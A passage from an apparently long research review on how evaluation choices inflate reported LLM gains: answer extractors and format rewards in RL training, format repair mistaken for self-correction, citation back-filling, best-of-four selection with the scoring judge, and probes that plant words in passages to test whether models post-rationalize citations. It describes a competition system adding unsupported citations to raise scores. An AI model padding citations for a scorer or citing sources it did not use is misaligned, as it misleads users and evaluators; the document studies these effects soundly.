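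Training can also make a model's answers harder for an extractor to parse. In a small pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, the share of outputs that the fixed extractor could parse fell after training from 90% to 68% on ARC-Challenge and from 70% to 38% on MMLU. Across the two tests, the score measured with the fixed extractor fell by 19 points. Among the answers it could parse, the trained model was slightly more accurate than the base model (75.5% versus 73.8%).

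In another pilot, which used a different prompt, the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave no readable answer in 45% of its MMLU outputs, and the trained version gave none in 24%. When the extractor could read an answer, the two versions were about equally accurate. Most of the gain under the fixed extractor came from stating an answer more often. This gain fits neither label well, because stating an answer helps a user even if the model has not become better at working answers out. The format share for that prompt was 31%, compared with 88% and 86% under the two main prompts.

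### Published gains and baselines that start too low

The SimpleRL-Zoo paper reports that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MMLU score from 38.0% to 56.6%. In Lyu's outputs for the same models, under the prompt that asks for a boxed answer, the score rises from 24.0% to 55.8% with a box-only extractor and from 53.6% to 57.4% with the fixed extractor. The three scores after training are within two points of each other, while the three before training differ by up to 30 points, which suggests that the published baseline may be too low. But SimpleRL-Zoo used different prompts and sampling settings, and its script was based on Qwen2.5-Math's code, whose extractor gives a loss of 12 points on Lyu's outputs. Working out how much of the published gain came from answer format would require the original responses.

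Many other releases could have the same problem. Lyu looked at 18 recent releases of reasoning models and found 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside the training domain. Developers extracted answers from generated text for 13 of these sets and used log-probabilities for one. For the other three, the method was unclear from both the paper and the code. The 18 releases are not a systematic sample, and the count shows only where a format gain could arise.

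In the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including some that claimed gains from random rewards or from a single training example. For each paper, they compared the untrained model's reported score with a reference score from the model's official release or a standardized re-evaluation. In most of the papers, the untrained model's reported score was well below the reference score, and in several, the trained model also scored below it. They suggest that the causes include answer format and parsing, sampling temperature, length limits and the lack of worked examples in the prompt. They argue that if fixing those settings gives the same improvement as training, the training has not shown new reasoning ability.

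A reader who spot-checked the essay objected that it compared scores from different evaluations. One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), reported 49% on MATH-500 for untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the essay's reference figure was 64.3%. If a better harness added those 15 points only to the untrained model's score, the paper's largest gain, 28.8 points with correct rewards, would shrink to about 13.5, but if it added them to the trained model's score too, the gain would not change. The only way to find out is to run both models through the same evaluation.

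The essay's three authors agreed that this would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained weights. They cited two other papers in which the untrained model also scored about 64%, and asked that future papers publish every response. The reader concluded that the seven papers had given too little evidence for their claims, which is weaker than saying the claims were false. That seems right, because a low baseline makes a reported gain unreliable but doesn't show how large the true gain is.

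In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran trained and untrained models with public weights through the same evaluation. Many of the models had started from small versions of DeepSeek-R1 that already reasoned at length, and further reinforcement learning gave these little or no statistically significant gain. Models trained directly from Qwen2.5-Math bases improved, but they often scored below the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Open-Reasoner-Zero was a consistent exception.

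Much of the gain that disappeared in that study was noise, which is a separate problem from format. AIME 2024, a competition test popular in this research, has 30 questions, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues changed only the random seed, the standard deviation of scores ranged from 5 to 15 points across models and tests. Changing the sampling temperature could move a score by up to 15 points, and running OpenRS-1.5B on different hardware moved its score by up to 8 points. Re-scoring stored outputs doesn't remove this noise, because the outputs came from a single run, so a gain that passes a format check can still be luck. The team recommends averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

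### Training on format alone

A more direct test rewards the model only for format. In the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, any response that contained an answer box earned the reward, whether or not the answer was right. Chandak and colleagues quote a gain of 16.4 points on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 28.8 points from rewarding correct answers. Lyu cites a format gain of 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. If the 15-point correction to the baseline applies only to the untrained model, both format gains nearly disappear. Lyu also cites a single-example training experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025), in which a format reward alone recovered most of the gain.

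These experiments show that a model can gain many points without any information about which answers are right. The points may not have come from better extraction, because training on format may also lead the model to finish more of its responses. Format alone also does not easily explain the effect of random rewards, which raised the score by 21.4 points in the same experiments, more than the format reward did, even though they did not favor boxed answers. The effect often failed to appear in Llama and OLMo models.

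*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compared training with and without a format requirement in the reward. The prompt asked for the answer after a "####" marker, and the usual reward required both the marker and the right number. With that reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 62.7 points on GSM8K, averaged over three training runs, when only answers after the marker counted. When the reward accepted right answers without the marker, the gain under the same scoring was 7.3 points. SmolLM2-1.7B gained 31.2 points with the usual reward and lost 0.8 points without the format requirement.

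They also tried replacing the marker with an answer box, in both the prompt and the reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B then gained 6.9 points, compared with 69.1 using the marker. SmolLM2 gained about 30 points either way. The models probably differed because Qwen already boxed its answers before training, while SmolLM2 did not reliably use either format. This agrees with Lyu's results on MATH-500 and on the 32B model, where the format gain almost vanished because the base model already put its answers where the extractor searched for them.

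Some evidence suggests that answer format does not explain every reported gain. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes RENT, a method that rewards a model for being confident in the tokens it writes, without using an answer key. Performance improved on GSM8K, MATH-500, two mathematics competitions and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gains appeared in Qwen, Mistral and Llama models, so a peculiarity of Qwen's formatting cannot easily explain all of them. But RENT may also affect format, because it works mainly by raising confidence near the final answer, and a model that becomes more certain there could settle on one way of writing it. RENT should therefore be compared with the same model trained on format alone, since a comparison with the untrained model cannot rule out format as the cause of the gains.

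### Strict scores, lenient scores and longer training

Chang and colleagues apply the same split as Lyu to models they trained themselves. They score the same GSM8K outputs with a strict and a lenient extractor. The strict extractor takes the first number after the "####" marker. The lenient one takes that number if it exists and otherwise the last number in the response.

| Model | Strict score before and after | Strict gain (points) | Lenient gain (points) |
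|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% → 75.4% | 64.3 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% → 41.5% | 31.3 | 5.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6% → 85.4% | 19.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% → 91.6% | 13.9 | −0.2 |

For the smallest model, about 93% of the strict gain disappears under the lenient extractor. Rewording the prompt alone achieved much of that gain, raising the model's strict score before training from 11.1% to 54.4%. Training then added 20 points instead of 64.

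The last number in a response is not always the answer the model settled on, so two people also read a sample of the responses. After weighting the sample, they estimated the smallest model's true gain at 2.1 to 4.8 points, depending on how unclear cases are counted. The statistical interval runs from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 30, which is too wide to establish that the answers improved at all. Strict scoring still greatly overstated the gain, because the strict gain exceeded the human estimate by at least 34 points even at the low end of the interval for that difference.

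Training a model on one answer format can also make it worse at following requests for another. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B followed a request for the "####" marker 95% of the time. After training with boxed answers, that rate fell by 35 to 74 points in four of five runs and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth. Most of the responses that left out the marker used a box instead. The new model would show only improvement on a benchmark that uses boxed answers, even though it would work worse for a company whose software reads the marker. A model can also include the marker but put the wrong answer after it. On MATH-500, one model trained with the marker did this in 67 of 500 responses that also gave the correct answer in a box.

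Du and colleagues used a similar pair of scores to study a longer training run. Their strict score requires the right answer inside a tag or box, and their lenient score ignores the format. After a short run with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the strict score rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, and the share of responses with a valid tag or box rose from 9.2% to 53.3%. The lenient score rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%.

They then tried to reproduce this change without training. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable parts to find the parts that training had strengthened most. These mainly corresponded to paragraph breaks, arithmetic symbols and the marks around mathematical expressions. Adding the same activity to the untrained model raised its strict score to 19.2% and its lenient score to 33.3%, about the same as after training. Adding activity in random directions did not produce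 the same peak.

After another 2,000 steps of training, both scores reached 40.8%, up from 5.0% strict and 30.0% lenient before training, and 98.3% of the responses had a valid tag or box. The strict gain was therefore about 36 points and the lenient gain about 11, which gives a format share of roughly 70%. An 11-point improvement in the answers themselves would be useful, but the evidence for it is moderate, since the scores in the shorter experiment carried uncertainties of around 8 points in each direction. Format also came first, with about 86% of the strengthening happening within the first 50 steps.

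Worked examples in the prompt can teach a model a format without changing its weights, which makes them a useful comparison with training. In one of Du and colleagues' tests, worked examples raised the untrained model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost equal to the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, they raised its score from 36.0% to 45.2%, but the trained model scored 61.4%. The argument that better prompting could replace training therefore looks strong for GSM8K but much weaker for MATH-500.

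Training can also produce a real gain without giving the model any new ability. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a model answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterward, and sampled the untrained model 64 times on each. It solved all 29 at least once, though a single attempt succeeded only 23.5% of the time. Many researchers say this kind of training brings out abilities the model already had. The trained model is still better for a user who asks only once. Format gain is narrower because it covers only answers that the model had already given and the extractor had missed.

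### Format repair that looks like self-correction

The same confusion can arise with no training at all. In self-revision, a model answers a question, receives a request to review its reasoning, and answers again. Researchers usually treat a rise in accuracy as a sign that the model found and fixed its mistakes. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split the change into three parts:

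total change = content change + answers recovered − answers lost

The content change is the share of questions that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong, counting only questions where the extractor could read the answers from both before and after training. An answer is recovered if it was unreadable before training and is readable and right afterward. It is lost if it was right before training and is unreadable afterward.

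On MMLU, revision raised the score of Qwen3.5-9B by 14.5 points. Of those, 13.8 came from answers that became readable after revision, and 0.7 came from changes to answers that were readable both times. Gemma-4-12B gained 4 points on the same test without changing any answer that was readable both times. The study covers 29 combinations of model, task and review prompt. In the 12 where at least 5% of the first answers were unreadable, the effect of format was typically 5.5 points larger than the effect of content.

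The choice of prompts could also change the sign of the total. With an early set of prompts, revision seemed to lower Qwen3.5-2B's MMLU score by 5.3 points, because many second responses ran out of space before reaching an answer. With repaired prompts, most of the unreadable responses were first responses, and revision seemed to raise the score by 8.0 points. Earlier studies disagree about whether self-correction helps or harms, and extraction failures like these could explain part of that disagreement.

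A recovered answer might still reflect a real change in the model's answer. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the written reasoning unchanged and forced the model to add a final answer in a readable form. If revision only repaired the format, this step should remove most of revision's apparent benefit. In the eight combinations with enough unreadable answers to test, it closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content change. For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, the gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. The remaining gain could be real corrections, or it could come from the extra request for an answer, which gives the model another chance to choose one. Jo and colleagues' Answer Regeneration has the same ambiguity.

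Revision did sometimes change the answers themselves. On TriviaQA, it improved Qwen3.5-4B's readable answers by 3 points. The smallest models changed their answers often, usually for the worse, and on ARC-Challenge revision lowered the content scores of the 0.8B and 2B models by about 5 points. The much larger Hy3 gained 27.5 points on MMLU, yet none of its answers changed on the 51% of questions where the extractor could read both versions. Revision may have made real corrections on the rest. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how many answers are readable before and after revision. Without those two numbers, a gain from self-correction could mean only that the model completed its response the second time.

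## Experiments on adding or correcting citations after the answer is written

Software that adds or corrects citations in a finished answer can raise its citation score without changing any of its sentences. Readers may still benefit because they get sources they can check. But the model has not become better at writing from sources, and evaluators cannot tell from the score alone whether an improvement came from the model or the software.

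### Citation recall, citation precision and back-filling

Many of these experiments use two measures from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). The paper's benchmark, ALCE, gives a system a question and a collection of millions of 100-word passages. The system must find relevant passages, write an answer and cite up to three passages for each sentence. ALCE then checks the citations with TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another.

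Let φ(p, s) be 1 if the entailment model judges that text p supports statement s, and 0 otherwise. If statement s cites a set of passages C, ALCE defines:

recall of s = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all passages in C joined together, s) = 1; otherwise 0

precision of a citation c = 1 if the recall of s is 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

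Citation recall is averaged over statements, and citation precision over citations. A statement with a missing or inadequate source lowers recall, and a citation that adds nothing lowers precision.

To add citations to a finished answer, the software splits the answer into statements, usually sentences, and scores how closely each candidate passage matches each statement. It then attaches the best match. The score usually measures similarity of meaning or wording, so the best match may not support the statement.

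Suppose a model writes three sentences about the Eiffel Tower, and three passages are available. Passage 1 gives the opening year, passage 2 gives the height, passage 3 describes nearby restaurants, and none mentions paint.

| Sentence | Cited before | Recall | Precise citations | Cited after | Recall | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. | 1, 3 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
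| The tower is 330 meters tall. | none | 0 | none | 2 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Painters recoat the tower every seven years. | 2 | 0 | 0 of 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Whole answer | | 1/3 | 1/3 | | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Before back-filling, the citations for the opening year fully support it, but the one to passage 3 counts as irrelevant because passage 1 is enough on its own. The height has no citation, and the sentence about paint cites a passage that does not support it. Back-filling doubles citation recall and precision without changing the answer's wording.

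The sentence about paint still gets a citation afterward, because the software attaches the closest passage even when no passage supports the sentence. A minimum matching score would leave that sentence uncited, which would raise precision to 100% but keep recall at 2/3. No other arrangement of these citations can do better. When software attaches one passage to each statement:

recall after back-filling = share of statements that some available passage supports × share of those statements that get a supporting passage

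Recall therefore cannot exceed the share of statements that some passage supports. Better matching can bring recall closer to this limit, but raising the limit requires more passages or different sentences. Allowing several citations per statement also helps a little, since two passages may together support a statement that neither supports alone.

### ALCE's results with ChatGPT

Gao and colleagues tested a March 2023 version of ChatGPT on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that each have several valid short answers. The models are now obsolete, but the results show how much each step around a fixed model can change its scores. In the table, answer correctness is the percentage of expected short answers that appear in the response.

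| Setup | Answer correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT reads five passages and cites while writing | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| Same, but software picks the best of four answers by citation recall | 40.2 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| ChatGPT writes without passages, then back-filling | 38.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| A small trained model reads five passages, then back-filling | 28.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |
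| First two sentences of the top passage, citing that passage | 18.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

For the back-filled answers, the software searched the top 100 passages for each question and attached one passage to each sentence as a citation. Recall and precision are equal at 26.7 because each sentence has only one citation, which counts toward both scores if it supports the sentence and toward neither if it doesn't.

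ChatGPT wrote nearly as many correct answers without passages as with them, but citations added afterward supported only about a quarter of the sentences it wrote without them. On ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, answers written without passages scored higher on correctness than answers written from passages (18.6 versus 12.0) but much lower on citation recall (15.5 versus 51.1). Gao and colleagues read the outputs and found that irrelevant passages had often distracted the model. Answers written from memory were often correct but hard to match with a source because they were unlike any retrieved passage.

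That difficulty could arise because the retrieved passages didn't support the sentences, or because the matching method missed passages that did. The top 100 passages contained 78.4% of ASQA's expected short answers, so the key facts were often available. But a sentence usually says more than the key fact, and a passage must support all of it to count. With the same back-filling step, the small trained model reached a recall of 58.1. It had read passages before writing, which probably made its sentences easier to support, but it was also a different model with less accurate answers.

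Copying the first two sentences of a passage and citing that passage gives almost perfect citation scores, but fewer than half as many correct answers as ChatGPT. ALCE reports answer correctness and fluency alongside citation scores partly to expose this shortcut, which would rank first on citation scores alone.

### Selecting answers with the scoring metric

In the best-of-four method, ChatGPT writes four answers to each question, and the software scores them with ALCE's own citation recall metric and keeps the highest-scoring one. The method changes neither the model's weights nor the text of any answer. It raised recall by 11.2 points and precision by 9.1, while answer correctness barely changed.

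Part of such a gain is bound to be illusory because the entailment model makes mistakes. In the human evaluation, it agreed with people on 85.1% of recall judgments. Suppose all four answers to a question are equally well cited. Their scores will still differ because of those mistakes, and the software will pick the answer that the entailment model overrates most. The reported score will be higher than the average for the four answers, even though the selected answer is no better than the others.

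Gao and colleagues measured this by asking people to judge the citations in sampled answers from ASQA and ELI5. The table gives the gains from selection in points, calculated from their scores.

| Measure | Gain by ALCE's score | Gain by human rating |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA recall | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| ASQA precision | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| ELI5 recall | 10.2 | 8.9 |
| ELI5 precision | 10.2 | 8.2 |

Selection improved the citations, but on ASQA, recall rose only about half as much in the human scores as in the automatic ones. On the other three measures, the human gain was at least 80% of the automatic gain. These proportions are rough because the sample was 100 examples. Without selection, the human and automatic recall scores were within about two points of each other, which suggests that selection caused most of the gap between them. People's ratings of how useful the answers were did not differ significantly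 between systems.

Selection can also distort comparisons between models. Vicuna-13B, an early open model, had a citation recall of 51.1 on ASQA, compared with 73.6 for ChatGPT, with one answer per question from each. Picking the best of four answers raised Vicuna's recall to 71.9. A fair comparison would apply the same selection to both models and score the answers with a judge that was not used in the selection.

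### Changing the citations and leaving the text alone

Two methods from 2024 give cleaner evidence about citation repair, because they keep the model's sentences and change only the links to sources.

In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained a separate Mistral-7B model to refine citations, a method they call Generate-then-Refine. The refiner takes a statement and the available passages and outputs only the numbers of the passages to cite. To make the training examples, they removed the citations from existing answers, tried every combination of passages for each statement, and kept the combinations that TRUE classified as supportive.

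*AGRAME* (Gangi Reddy, Attia and colleagues, 2024) presents PropCite, which matches units smaller than sentences. A language model divides each sentence into propositions, each stating one fact. The software then compares the words of each proposition with the passages that the model had read. It encodes the whole sentence first, so that each proposition keeps its context. In one example, a sentence about the golfer Francis Ouimet mentions a win in September. When the proposition about the win is encoded in context, it matches a passage on the U.S. Open. When it is encoded separately, it loses the month and matches a passage about a different tournament he won.

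The table shows results on ASQA. The two methods used different selections of passages, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

| Method and model | Recall before and after | Precision before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Generate-then-Refine, Llama-2-7B | 19.8 → 42.3 | 33.5 → 67.3 |
| Generate-then-Refine, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.6 → 53.8 | 51.9 → 55.8 |
| Generate-then-Refine, Llama-3-8B | 67.4 → 65.4 | 64.8 → 68.1 |
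| PropCite, Qwen1.5 4B | 21.3 → 54.5 | 26.9 → 48.9 |
| PropCite, Mistral 7B | 69.5 → 74.2 | 64.9 → 65.7 |

Both methods help most when the model cites badly. The recall gap shrinks from 48 points to 23 between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and from 48 to 20 between Qwen1.5 4B and Mistral 7B. So more than half of the apparent grounding gap in each pair came from how the models attached citations. The remaining gap could come from matching errors or from sentences that no passage supports, which Gangi Reddy and colleagues expect to be more common in weaker models' output.

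Attaching more citations raises recall but lowers precision. When the software matched whole sentences from Mistral 7B and cited only the best passage, precision was 69.0 and recall was 67.5. Citing the best two passages raised recall to 72.6 but lowered precision to 51.2. With its default setting, PropCite had a precision of 65.7 and a recall of 74.2. Requiring a minimum matching score raised precision to 69.2 and lowered recall to 71.1. A developer can therefore change either score by several points by adjusting one threshold.

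Generate-then-Refine has a weakness similar to that of ALCE's best-of-four method. It used TRUE both to choose the refiner's training targets and to score its output, so the refiner could have learned TRUE's mistakes. Qian and colleagues checked this by having GPT-3.5 Turbo score the answers of two Llama models instead. The two judges gave quite different absolute scores but agreed on which answers had better citations. Qian and colleagues conclude that the improvement is real, which is likely for the weak models, where the gains are large. But a second language model is a weaker check than human readers, and the check used a dataset the refiner had trained on.

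The team also proposed its own versions of both measures. Its recall measure leaves out any uncited statement that the available passages, taken together, do not support. This is meant to exclude transitional phrases and common knowledge, which need no source, but it also excludes uncited false claims. If the sentence about painting the Eiffel Tower had no citation, this rule would drop it from the denominator and recall would be 100%. This is similar to dropping unreadable answers from an accuracy score.

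Qian and colleagues' precision measure is more lenient than ALCE's about overlapping sources. If two passages contain the same necessary fact, ALCE may count both as irrelevant, because the statement is still supported when either one is removed. The new measure accepts both. For GPT-3.5 Turbo's refined answers on ASQA, precision was 55.8 under ALCE's rule and 87.1 under the new one. The 31-point difference is far larger than the 3.9 points the refiner added under ALCE's rule. Qian and colleagues report both measures, since either can be preferable depending on whether readers want few citations or thorough ones.

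### Citing during generation or afterward

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* compares citing sources while writing the answer with adding citations afterward, on four datasets. All but one of the methods it tests use Llama 3.1 8B.

Unlike ALCE, the study scores citations by whether they match each dataset's reference citations, so a citation that supports the sentence but is missing from the reference list counts as wrong. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and coverage, the share of reference citations that appear in the response. Both are percentages.

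| Dataset and method | During: F1 | During: coverage | Afterward: F1 | Afterward: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE, prompt only | 13.0 | 27.4 | 88.1 | 78.4 |
| ALCE, with retrieval | 31.9 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 62.0 |
| ALCE, advanced methods | 20.5 | 37.2 | 42.2 | 74.8 |
| FEVER, prompt only | 27.2 | 50.2 | 21.2 | 75.2 |
| FEVER, with retrieval | 76.9 | 70.2 | 67.1 | 75.4 |
| FEVER, advanced methods | 93.7 | 27.2 | 76.6 | 74.4 |

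On FEVER, a set of factual claims to check against Wikipedia, citing during generation gave higher F1 scores. Citing afterward gave higher coverage on both datasets. Two university library staff members also rated 100 responses for each combination of method and dataset. On average, the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of the responses cited afterward and 69% of those cited during generation. The raters found invented or out-of-collection citations in 37% and 41% of the responses, respectively. The study recommends citing afterward for high-stakes uses and citing during generation where precision matters most.

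That recommendation needs an experiment that varies only when citations are added, but this one varies several other things too. On ALCE, the two approaches start from different answers, because one prompts the model for text with citations and the other begins with a draft that has none. On FEVER, the later step attaches a citation to a fixed claim, while the generation-time method must also write the claim. The advanced methods also differ in how they search. The one that cites afterward retrieves evidence repeatedly and verifies its citations, so its advantage on ALCE could come from better searching.

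The rows with retrieval are the closest to a fair comparison, since both approaches use the same kind of retriever and reranker. In those rows, the F1 scores differ by only 2 points on ALCE, and citing during generation leads by 10 points on FEVER. Coverage is still higher for citing afterward, but it is hard to interpret. The study defines it in almost the same words as citation recall, yet the same system has a recall of 27.7% and a coverage of 62.0% on ALCE.

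The 88.1 in the top row is even harder to explain. The method that scored it has no retrieval step, yet it had a precision of 100% and more than twice the score of any method that used retrieval. The same method scored 4.0 on LongBench-Cite, a set of questions about long documents. Its published prompt also asks the model to answer and insert citations in a single request, so it doesn't really add citations afterward. The study can show that some complete systems match the reference citations better than others, but not that the timing was the cause.

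Qian and colleagues ran a smaller test that keeps the text fixed. They removed two Llama models' citations and added new ones wherever a sentence shared enough wording with a passage. The new citations were better than Llama-2-7B's own but worse than Llama-3-8B's. This agrees with their other results, in which a later step helped models that cited badly but could harm those that cited well.

### Newer and stronger models

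In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2. They separated two problems that a single citation score combines. In a response failure, the answer is wrong and no source could support it. In a citation failure, the answer is right but the model does not cite all the evidence. To measure citation failure alone, they scored citations only on questions the model answered correctly. They also used datasets with known evidence, so they did not need an entailment model to judge whether the cited sources supported the answer.

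When a single document contained the evidence, nearly every model with more than three billion parameters cited it over 95% of the time, which leaves a later step almost nothing to correct. MuSiQue, where each answer depends on a chain of two to four documents, was harder. GPT-5.2 cited 87.0% of the necessary documents, Qwen3-32B 76.1% and Llama-3.1-8B 54.3%. A search program that chose the citations afterward found 70.4%, so it would have improved Llama-3.1-8B's citations and worsened those of the other two models.

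This comparison favors the search program because it received the correct answer along with the question. A real back-filling step would have only the model's answer. The scores also cover different sets of questions, since each model's score includes only the questions it answered correctly, while the search program's score includes all of them.

Buchmann and Gurevych then combined the model's own citations with scores from search programs and from the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next token. For each of the six models they tried, the full combination had the highest average score, and it beat the model's own citations in every pairing of model and dataset except one. Combining the model's citations with other scores, instead of replacing them, therefore seems to avoid most of the harm that back-filling can do to a stronger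 model.

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* tests a method that repairs quotations. The model names a document and quotes the supporting text. If the quotation is slightly wrong, the software replaces it with the most similar text from the same document. On ASQA, Qwen3-8B's score for quoting the right text rose from 12.8 to 61.9 with this repair. Its score for naming the right document also rose, from 33.9 to 81.0, although repairing a quotation does not change which document the model named. The 49-point gain in the quotation score therefore probably reflects other differences too, such as new outputs or the treatment of invalid citations.

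Results on other data were mixed. On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, the quotation score rose from 6.2 to 24.2 for Qwen3-8B but fell from 28.8 to 20.9 for Gemma-3-12B. In the same study, ordinary back-filling scored 93.7 on ASQA for naming the right document but only 47.4 on BioASQ. ASQA questions came with an average of 1.6 documents and BioASQ questions with five, so choosing the right one was much easier on ASQA.

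### What later repair cannot recover

Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, shows the ceiling at work in a complete research assistant. A four-billion-parameter model searched a fixed collection of papers and wrote cited briefs on 63 topics. The reference list for each topic came from a real paper. Chaganti measured how often a cited source supported its claim, and what share of the reference papers the brief cited. That share is also called citation recall, but it concerns papers instead of sentences, and it splits into two factors:

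share of reference papers cited = share that the search found × share of the found papers that the model cited

Chaganti tried three repairs on finished briefs: dropping unsupported claims, rewriting weak claims and attaching different citations. All three produced similar increases in the share of claims that their sources supported, but they also reduced the share of reference papers cited. Multiplying the two measures gave about 0.19 with or without repair. The judge that scored the briefs came from a different model family than the one used for repairs, which avoids the problem of selecting and scoring with the same judge.

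Changes made before the answer was written helped more than changes made afterward. Showing the model 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400 raised the share of supported claims from 0.45 to 0.58. The share of reference papers cited stayed near 0.40 because the search had missed many of them. When Chaganti gave the model the reference papers directly, that share rose to about 0.60. A repair step that uses only the papers already found cannot produce that gain.

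Software can exceed the limit on sentence-level recall by deleting sentences that no source supports. *AtomCite* (2026) corrects citations to pages in long documents by moving a citation when the evidence is on another page and removing the claim when it finds no evidence. On a test set with deliberately inserted errors, it raised citation precision from 34.3% to between 87% and 90% and kept about 92% of the correct claims. CiteFix moved citations well but could not remove invented claims. On naturally occurring errors, *AtomCite* acted on at least 97% of the confirmed mistakes, but when the right fix was a different page, it found that page only 51% to 59% of the time.

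### Citations added for the scorer

A repair step can also target the metric directly. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Truong and Tian, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to write fact-checking articles from supplied sources. The final score was the average of four measures: agreement with a professional article, citation precision, citation recall, and evidence coverage, which rewards using all the supplied sources. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the articles, and fixed rules then repaired the citations.

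Some of the rules fix mismatched brackets and replace file names with web addresses, since the scorer ignores citations in any other form. These repairs help readers too. Other rules add citations that support no particular claim. If the article mentions a source's file name but never cites it, the software appends the citation as a separate sentence at the end. For sources that were empty or seemed irrelevant, it adds a sentence that begins "The following sources were consulted but could not be accessed" and lists them as citations. Truong and Tian state that they designed these steps to raise the automatic scores and that the steps do not check whether the citations support the text.

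The system came third of nine teams, with an average of 0.428 compared with 0.272 for the organizers' baseline, which used GPT-5-mini. Its evidence coverage was 0.902 compared with the baseline's 0.329, and the other three measures were similar. Since coverage is a quarter of the average, it accounts for about 0.143 of the 0.156-point lead, or 92%. Not all of that came from the added citations, because the system also showed the model at least one sentence from every source it judged relevant. Scoring the same articles without the added citations would show how much they contributed. For the empty sources, at least, the coverage credit cannot reflect evidence in the article, because those files contained almost no text.

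## Tests of whether a cited source was used

Truong and Tian's software cites nearly empty files, and anyone who opens them will see that they support nothing. A citation that supports the statement but played no part in producing it is harder to notice. Suppose a model receives a passage about Berlin and the question "What is the capital of Germany?" It answers "Berlin" and cites the passage. The response looks the same whether the model took the answer from the passage or had learned it in training and then cited a passage that matched.

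*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) defines a citation as faithful if the model received the cited document and the document both supports the claim and causally influenced it. A reader can check support by comparing the document with the answer, but this doesn't show whether the document influenced the claim. Post-rationalization is the paper's term for answering from memory and then looking for a passage to cite.

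A back-filled citation is not evidence that the model used the source, because the matching software only compares the finished sentence with the passages. It would attach the same passage whether the model had copied, remembered or guessed the sentence. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful "by design". That is slightly too strong when the model read the passages before writing, since the software may happen to pick the one the model used.

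A citation that the model writes itself could be better evidence, since the model produces it along with the statement.

### The planting probe

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. Their probe has four steps:

1. The model reads five passages, answers a question and cites its sources.
2. The researchers copy a few cited words from the answer and add them to the end of another passage.
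3. The model answers the question again, with the altered passage among its sources.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for the same words.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) reproduced the probe in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one example, they asked Qwen2.5-7B who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, even though passage 1 was still there.

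Wallat and colleagues report in their abstract that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". The 57% comes from one of three conditions, in which they planted the original words in a passage that the model had judged relevant but had not cited. It covers only the tests in which those words reappeared in the new answer.

| Where the words went | All tests | Words reappeared | Altered passage cited | Share of tests where words reappeared | Share of all tests |
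|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| A relevant passage the model had not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| A passage cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

Leaving out the other tests is reasonable, because without the original words there is no matching citation to check. But 57% is the success rate of a deliberate manipulation, not the share of Command R+'s ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Command R+ also cited about three of the five passages for each statement, so the altered passage could gain a citation without replacing another.

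### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original source. They also added a control that repeats the test without the planted words:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the words planted − share citing it without them

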